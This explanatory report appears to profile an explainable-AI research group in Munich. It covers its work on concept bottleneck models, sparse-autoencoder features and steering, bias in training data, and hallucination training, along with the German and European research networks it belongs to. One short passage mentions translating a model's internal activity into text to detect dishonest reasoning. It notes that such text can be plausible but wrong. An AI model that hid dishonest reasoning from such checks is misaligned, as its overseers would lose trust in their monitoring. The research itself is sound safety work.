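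Schmalwasser and colleagues did not test the remedy in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, so the Jena results don't refute it. The results do suggest that developers would do better to check the concept scores instead of accuracy, either against known labels or on altered pictures like those in *SUB*. For the problem of unfamiliar-looking pictures, there is also a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task. If a simple classifier can easily tell the pictures used to teach the concepts from the task's pictures, the concepts are likely to transfer badly. In the Jena experiments, this measure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual errors.

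### Looking for features inside the model

Concept bottleneck models start from a list of concepts that people have chosen. Sparse autoencoders work the other way round and look for whatever features a model already uses. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a single position in the list, called a neuron, may respond to things as unrelated as mobile phones and rulers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list v as a new and usually longer list a, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. In the simplest version, training minimises

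‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

where v̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises poor rebuilding, the second penalises large or numerous entries in a, and λ sets the balance. The hope is that each entry, or feature, will then stand for one thing.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) devised a score for this, which is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the feature. The similarity is measured by a separate vision model. A feature that responds only to koalas scores high. The best neuron in CLIP scored 0.01, while the best features in the widest autoencoders reached 1.00. Part of this gap probably comes from how the score is calculated, since an ordinary neuron is at least slightly active for most pictures, so its score averages over all of them. Typical scores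 rose with width until the autoencoder had four times as many features as CLIP had neurons, and then fell.

To see whether the score matches human judgement, the researchers showed people two sets of 16 pictures, each set belonging to one neuron or feature, and asked which set looked more alike. They collected answers to 1,000 questions from 71 people. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two sets' scores were close and 94% when they were far apart.

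People can agree on what a feature looks like even if the model doesn't use it, so Pach and colleagues' more important experiment tested how changing features affected the output. They used LLaVA, a chatbot that processes images through CLIP. Given a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, it wrote one that mentioned the colour white. As the researchers turned up a feature that responds to pencils, the poem shifted towards the attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. When they turned down a "knife" feature, LLaVA left the knives out of its description of a cutting board but still mentioned the strawberries.

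They repeated this with 1,000 features and one-word answers, and measured how well each answer matched the pictures that activate the feature. Before steering, the answers matched only slightly better than unrelated words and pictures do. Steering improved the match, on average, by about half the gap between unrelated and correct pairs, so the effect isn't limited to a few striking examples. But it depends on setting features to artificial values, and a feature that can dominate a poem at full strength may have little influence on LLaVA's ordinary answers.

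Seven months later, Akata and one of her doctoral researchers offered a more modest account of such features in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025). They compare the features to the output of topic models, an older kind of program that describes each document in a collection as a mixture of themes, perhaps 70% sport and 30% money. They assume that the list of numbers for a picture or text is a sum of many small contributions, each in the direction of one theme, plus noise. Under some further assumptions, finding the most probable mixture of themes means minimising the same kind of expression as above, a rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total weight of the themes.

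They conclude that features are themes that combine to describe an input, not single-meaning mechanisms that people can use to steer a model. They cite other researchers' failed attempts at steering and findings that simpler methods are better at detecting concepts. They think sparse autoencoders are best used to survey large collections. On text, the topics they extracted were more coherent than those of eight existing topic models, as judged by a language model. They also used the method to trace how subjects changed across 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints. Domestic scenes became rarer after about 1800, and landscapes became more common in the 20th century.

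Mathematically, one can read a sparse autoencoder as a topic model, but other statistical models lead to the same expression, so the claim about steering has to rest on experiments. The two papers' experimental results are closer than their titles suggest. A poem that drifts towards pencils is roughly what one would expect from strengthening a theme. Neither paper shows that adjusting one feature can correct a specific mistake without changing anything else, which is what a developer would need.

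### Finding faults and repairing them

Akata argues that explanations should help people build better models, which requires that kind of correction. Two other studies by the group start from known failings of AI models, and one gets closer to a fix than the other.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked in training data for the source of bias. LAION-400M contains 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and developers have used it to train open versions of CLIP. The researchers ran a detector that found 276.8 million people in the pictures, discarded the smallest detections, and used classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of the remaining 199.9 million people. These labels are rough, especially for ethnicity, which the classifiers marked as "unclear" for more than half of the people. On a sample of 648 pictures, however,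 the classifiers agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

The share of men was 57% higher in pictures whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words than in the dataset as a whole. The share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high. The shares perceived as White and as East Asian were each 22% lower.

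The team then took more than 2,000 words for occupations and social roles and compared two measures for each: how often it appeared with pictures of women in the data, and how strongly trained models linked it to women. A straight-line relationship between the two accounted for roughly 60% to 70% of the differences between words, both in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data came from a larger collection of the same kind. This analysis would miss a general tilt towards men that affected all the words equally. The results on ethnicity were inconclusive because the data contained too few examples.

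This study explains a model's behaviour by its training data instead of its inner workings, and it suggests rebalancing the data as an obvious fix. But Girrbach and colleagues did not train a model on rebalanced data to see whether the bias shrank, so the data is only a likely cause and the fix is untested.

In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that describe things that aren't in a picture, and carried out a repair. They asked questions in which a single detail was false, so the correct answer was always "no". InternVL3.5-14B, an open model from 2025, got about 80% right when the question named only one object, but about 20% when the false detail was in a longer, otherwise accurate description.

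For the main test, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions in pairs, one true to the picture and one with a false detail. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got both questions right, so guessing would score 4%. They then trained the model further on up to 160,000 examples, each with a good answer to prefer and a bad one to avoid. The table shows accuracy on the smaller of their two test sets, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison.

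| Question about | InternVL3.5-14B before | After training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects | 74.5% | 80.0% | 75.7% |
| Several attributes | 68.1% | 78.9% | 77.3% |
| Several relations | 47.0% | 71.2% | 77.8% |
| "What" questions with a false premise | 21.8% | 30.1% | 58.2% |

The training didn't make the model worse at other tasks; its average on six general tests rose slightly, from 68.0% to 69.4%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well make fewer such mistakes.

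*FINER* is the group's clearest success at correcting flawed outputs, but Xiao and colleagues did it without explaining them. They found the weakness by testing and fixed it with examples of the same weakness, without looking inside the model, so the result fits the case for testing at least as well as it fits Akata's case for explanation. In the steering experiments, Pach and colleagues found a component inside the model and adjusted it, but there was no mistake to correct. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* diagnoses a problem and tests a repair, but the diagnosis came from algebra about the model's design, not from the model's explanations, and the repair was to a method of explanation.

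### Turning internal activity into text

People have to work out from examples what each feature in a sparse autoencoder means. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried a more direct approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, training Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. The company says that understanding a model's inner workings in plain language makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

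Such text has the same problem as the written reasons of 2016. A fluent sentence about a model's internal activity can be specific, plausible and wrong. One way to test its reliability would be to adapt what Bader and colleagues did with birds, by changing one thing inside the model and checking whether the text changes to match.

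## The institute in the Munich and German research networks

Doctoral researchers did much of this experimental work. Akata's institute recruits them through the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) and the European network ELLIS, which also connect the institute with other research groups. The two networks overlap a good deal, and MCML belongs to a national network of six AI centres.

### MCML

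According to Wikipedia, the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a joint centre of LMU Munich and TUM, was founded in 2018 and has four directors: Bernd Bischl, Daniel Cremers, Daniel Rückert and Thomas Seidl. The federal research ministry and the state of Bavaria fund it. Akata presumably belongs to MCML through her TUM professorship, since Helmholtz Munich is not one of the two institutions behind the centre.

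Akata is one of nearly 90 principal investigators at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). In June 2026, MCML listed two postdoctoral researchers and nine doctoral students in her group, about 3% of the more than 330 junior researchers Albrecht reports in *Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML)*.

Akata did not co-write seven of the 62 papers on the same page, so the list somewhat overstates the group's joint work. Two of the seven, the 2023 papers on segmenting medical images, predate the institute and are probably there because Rui Xiao, who co-wrote them, is now a doctoral student in the group. Another is a 2025 paper that Kirill Bykov, now a postdoctoral researcher with Akata, wrote with Klaus-Robert Müller, a co-director of the AI centre in Berlin. MCML seems to credit a group with its members' papers regardless of their co-authors.

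Doctoral posts are probably the most valuable thing MCML offers a group like Akata's. MCML's *Call for Fully Funded PhD Positions 2027* (2026) advertises only "several" posts, each with three years of full funding on the public-sector pay scale, so membership may bring a principal investigator a funded student but doesn't guarantee one.

MCML also funds travel through its AI X-Change programme. Rickmer Schulte, a doctoral student at LMU, used this funding to spend five months at Stanford in 2026 and wrote about the stay in MCML's *News*. Akata's students can presumably apply for the same funding. The centre also publicises its members' work. Besides the film about Akata's views on trust, it published a feature about her group's *FINER* study in April 2026.

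### How doctoral students reach the group

In October 2025 the group announced that it was "hiring ONLY" through ELLIS and MCML, in a notice that Akata (2025) shared on Bluesky. Candidates had to apply to one of the two programmes and name Akata as their preferred supervisor.

In the current MCML round, applications close on 7 December 2026, interviews run until early February, decisions follow at the end of March, and the new students start in July. The ELLIS programme also recruits once a year. A group that hires only through these programmes can't quickly replace a student who leaves or take on someone for a project that wins funding in the spring.

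In return, it can choose from a far larger pool than a small institute could attract by itself. ELLIS applicants can apply to many labs in Europe with a single form. ELLIS counted more than 3,160 interested candidates in its 2023/24 round, and 120 early-career researchers joined the programme in 2024, or about one for every 26 candidates. (Some of the 3,160 may never have completed an application.)

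The programme can also bring in a senior researcher from elsewhere. Akata supervised Jae Myung Kim, an ELLIS doctoral student in Tübingen, who also worked closely with Cordelia Schmid, Akata's own doctoral supervisor. MCML lists two papers by Kim, Schmid and Akata, both about generating training images from a few examples.

### ELLIS and its Munich unit

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network that researchers founded in 2018 to keep leading AI research in Europe. By early 2025 it had 43 sites in 16 countries.

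Most ELLIS sites are units, which are groups of researchers at existing institutions. According to ELLIS, a unit has to invest at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years and commit at least €300,000 a year to network activities. An ELLIS institute is much bigger, with about €100 million for infrastructure alone. The first is in Tübingen, and Cyber Valley's *BMBF establishes ELLIS as the European networking platform for AI researchers* puts the Hector Foundation's contribution to it at €100 million.

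TUM and Helmholtz Munich jointly coordinate the ELLIS unit in Munich. It was founded in 2020 and had 36 members in September 2025 (ELLIS, 2025). Cremers, one of MCML's directors, runs it with Fabian Theis of Helmholtz Munich.

The unit's stated mission is to tackle "explainability, reliability, and trustworthiness in AI", which is very similar to the mission of Akata's institute. The unit is four years older than the institute, so other people in Munich may well have worked on these problems before Akata arrived, although the mission statement could have been written after the unit was founded. In medicine, the unit aims to use explainable methods to help doctors use machine learning with confidence.

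The research examples in the profile are about topics other than explainability. They are a method for reconstructing how about 1.7 million mouse embryo cells developed, a method for recovering a camera's movements from video, and a test of vision-language models on satellite data. Akata appears in the profile only as a keynote speaker at a workshop that the unit ran with Helmholtz AI. On this evidence, explainability is more a shared heading for the unit than a joint research programme.

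### The six German AI centres

Germany has six national AI centres. Five are at universities: MCML, BIFOLD in Berlin, the Lamarr Institute in North Rhine-Westphalia, ScaDS.AI in Dresden and Leipzig, and the Tübingen AI Center. The sixth is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The centres take turns coordinating the network for a year each, according to the Lamarr Institute's *The German AI Centers*.

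The five university centres began as temporary projects. In November 2020 the federal government and the five host states agreed to make them permanent, and the new funding started on 1 July 2022. TU Berlin's *Multi-million funding for AI research “made in Berlin”* (2022) puts the total at €100 million a year, half from the federal government and half from the states. Each centre was to get between €19.2 million and €22 million a year from 2023.

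If MCML divided its share equally among its nearly 90 principal investigators, each would get between €210,000 and €250,000 a year. That would pay for a few doctoral researchers per group, but not for training a large model. MCML doesn't divide the money equally, so the figure only indicates the scale of the funding.

In 2024 Akata moved from Tübingen to Munich, each home to one of these centres, and she continued to work with researchers in Tübingen. *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, a 2025 conference paper, examines how to combine separately trained models. *WikiBigEdit*, from the same year, tests how well language models can absorb a long series of factual updates. Matthias Bethge, a director of the Tübingen AI Center, co-authored both.

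This link may have depended heavily on Karsten Roth, who left after finishing his doctorate in June 2025. Bethge is an author of five entries on MCML's list for Akata's group, two of them versions of the same work, and Roth is an author of all five. The list, which ends in June 2026, has no paper with Bethge after July 2025, but other projects may be under way.

### What the networks add

One argument for spreading research over many sites is that it can help professors like Akata. Professors in Germany often have to change university to advance. If the new university belongs to the same networks as the old one, they can recruit through the same programmes and share students with former colleagues. ELLIS argues more generally that networks of several centres can build on existing strengths and act quickly.

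The German AI centres grew quickly at first. By October 2023, 15 months after their permanent funding began, they had filled three new professorships, were filling 17 more, and had set up or were setting up over 15 junior research groups, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *AI centers are the foundation of the German AI ecosystem* (2023).

Networks may also bring together people who develop methods and people who have data. The review of explainable AI in remote sensing has Xiaoxiang Zhu, another MCML principal investigator, as its last author. There is less evidence of such collaboration in health. Akata and Theis have written one paper together since the move, in two versions, and judging by its title, it is about a general method for separating the factors behind a set of data.

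It is harder to show that the networks caused any of this. Researchers who work well together tend to continue whether or not they share a network, and Akata has also kept publishing with Trevor Darrell at Berkeley, which belongs to neither the German network nor ELLIS. Recruitment is better evidence of the networks' influence, because the group has chosen to hire all its doctoral students through them.

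These bodies overlap, so it is hard to say what each contributes. Cremers and Theis both help to direct the ELLIS unit. Cremers also helps to direct MCML, while Theis is a principal investigator there and heads the Computational Health Center. When one of Akata's students publishes a paper, the institute, TUM and MCML can all count it as their own output, and so can ELLIS if the student came through its programme.

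Munich isn't unusual in this. A new ELLIS unit in North Rhine-Westphalia builds on the Lamarr Institute, according to the University of Bonn. ELIAS, a European network for AI and sustainability, builds on ELLIS, and its research arm admits only institutions that already belong to an ELLIS unit. ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *ELIAS* gives the network's budget as about €11 million for 35 partners over four years. An equal split would give each partner less than €80,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher.

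CFG, a European think tank, argues more generally against spreading resources so widely. It says that research on the most capable models benefits from having talent and computing power in one place, as at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that fragmentation in Europe drives good researchers to Silicon Valley, London and Beijing. The five German centres' €100 million a year is very little compared with those companies' budgets. Roth's departure for Google DeepMind is a small example of researchers leaving for such companies, although the job is in Zurich.

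The budget figures leave out some public money. According to Albrecht, almost a third of MCML's professors are involved in AI professorships under Bavaria's Hightech Agenda, a €5.5 billion investment programme. CFG's argument also applies less to Akata's subject than to building new models, because a small group can examine a model that somebody else has paid to train. But the group needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't normally give outsiders for their best models. Akata's group ran its experiments on internal features with open models such as CLIP and LLaVA. For this kind of work, being outside the leading companies may matter more than being spread over several German cities.

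A good evaluation could settle some of this, but no evaluation of the five university centres seems to have been published since their permanent funding began. The closest substitute is the scientific review that preceded the funding decision of December 2021, but that review was too early to show what the permanent funding achieved.

The public instead gets selected successes. MCML's *Research Highlights from Germany’s AI Competence Centers* (2026) describes an overview that includes an open European language model, the company Aignostics, which develops explainable AI for pathology, and KITTI, a well-known set of test data for self-driving cars. KITTI dates from 2012, a decade before the permanent funding, so it is weak evidence of what that funding achieved. When the six centres met in Stuttgart in October 2026, Cremers presented five MCML projects with practical impact, including a robotics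 start-up but none from Akata's group (MCML, 2026).

Judging the centres properly would require comparing them with similar groups that didn't get the funding, or at least tracking the same groups from before 2022. Counting papers would not be enough, because many institutions can count the same paper as their own.

### The European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence

On 20 November 2026, MCML announced that it was part of another network, the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI). The European Commission has selected ELAI to pilot a "distributed, virtual institute" for frontier and fundamental AI research. Its members will work together from their own sites rather than a central campus.

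The description closely matches the European Commission's *Apply AI* funding call, which is very probably the one ELAI won. The call is for a pilot within RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a virtual institute that the Commission launched in November 2025 to pool resources for AI research and the use of AI in other sciences. The winning consortium must draw up a five-year research agenda with explicit targets, run joint projects, and support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, some with supervisors at more than one institute. ELLIS already does some of this, and under the call, the consortium should work closely with existing networks.

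DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* gives the call's total budget as €17 million, which is also the maximum for a single project. That is less than the five German university centres get in three months, and ELAI would have to share it among its members. It isn't clear how much MCML would receive.

ELAI is easy to confuse with the European Future AI Lab, a separate public-private venture that the French president's office announced on 2 December 2026 in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the venture's initial funding at more than €1 billion, nearly 60 times the budget of the ELAI call, and its expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

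Helmholtz Munich and Akata seem to have no publicly stated role in ELAI so far. Akata's group could take part through MCML. The call also requires the consortium to invite other leading labs and individual experts to express interest during its first year, so Helmholtz Munich could join under its own name.
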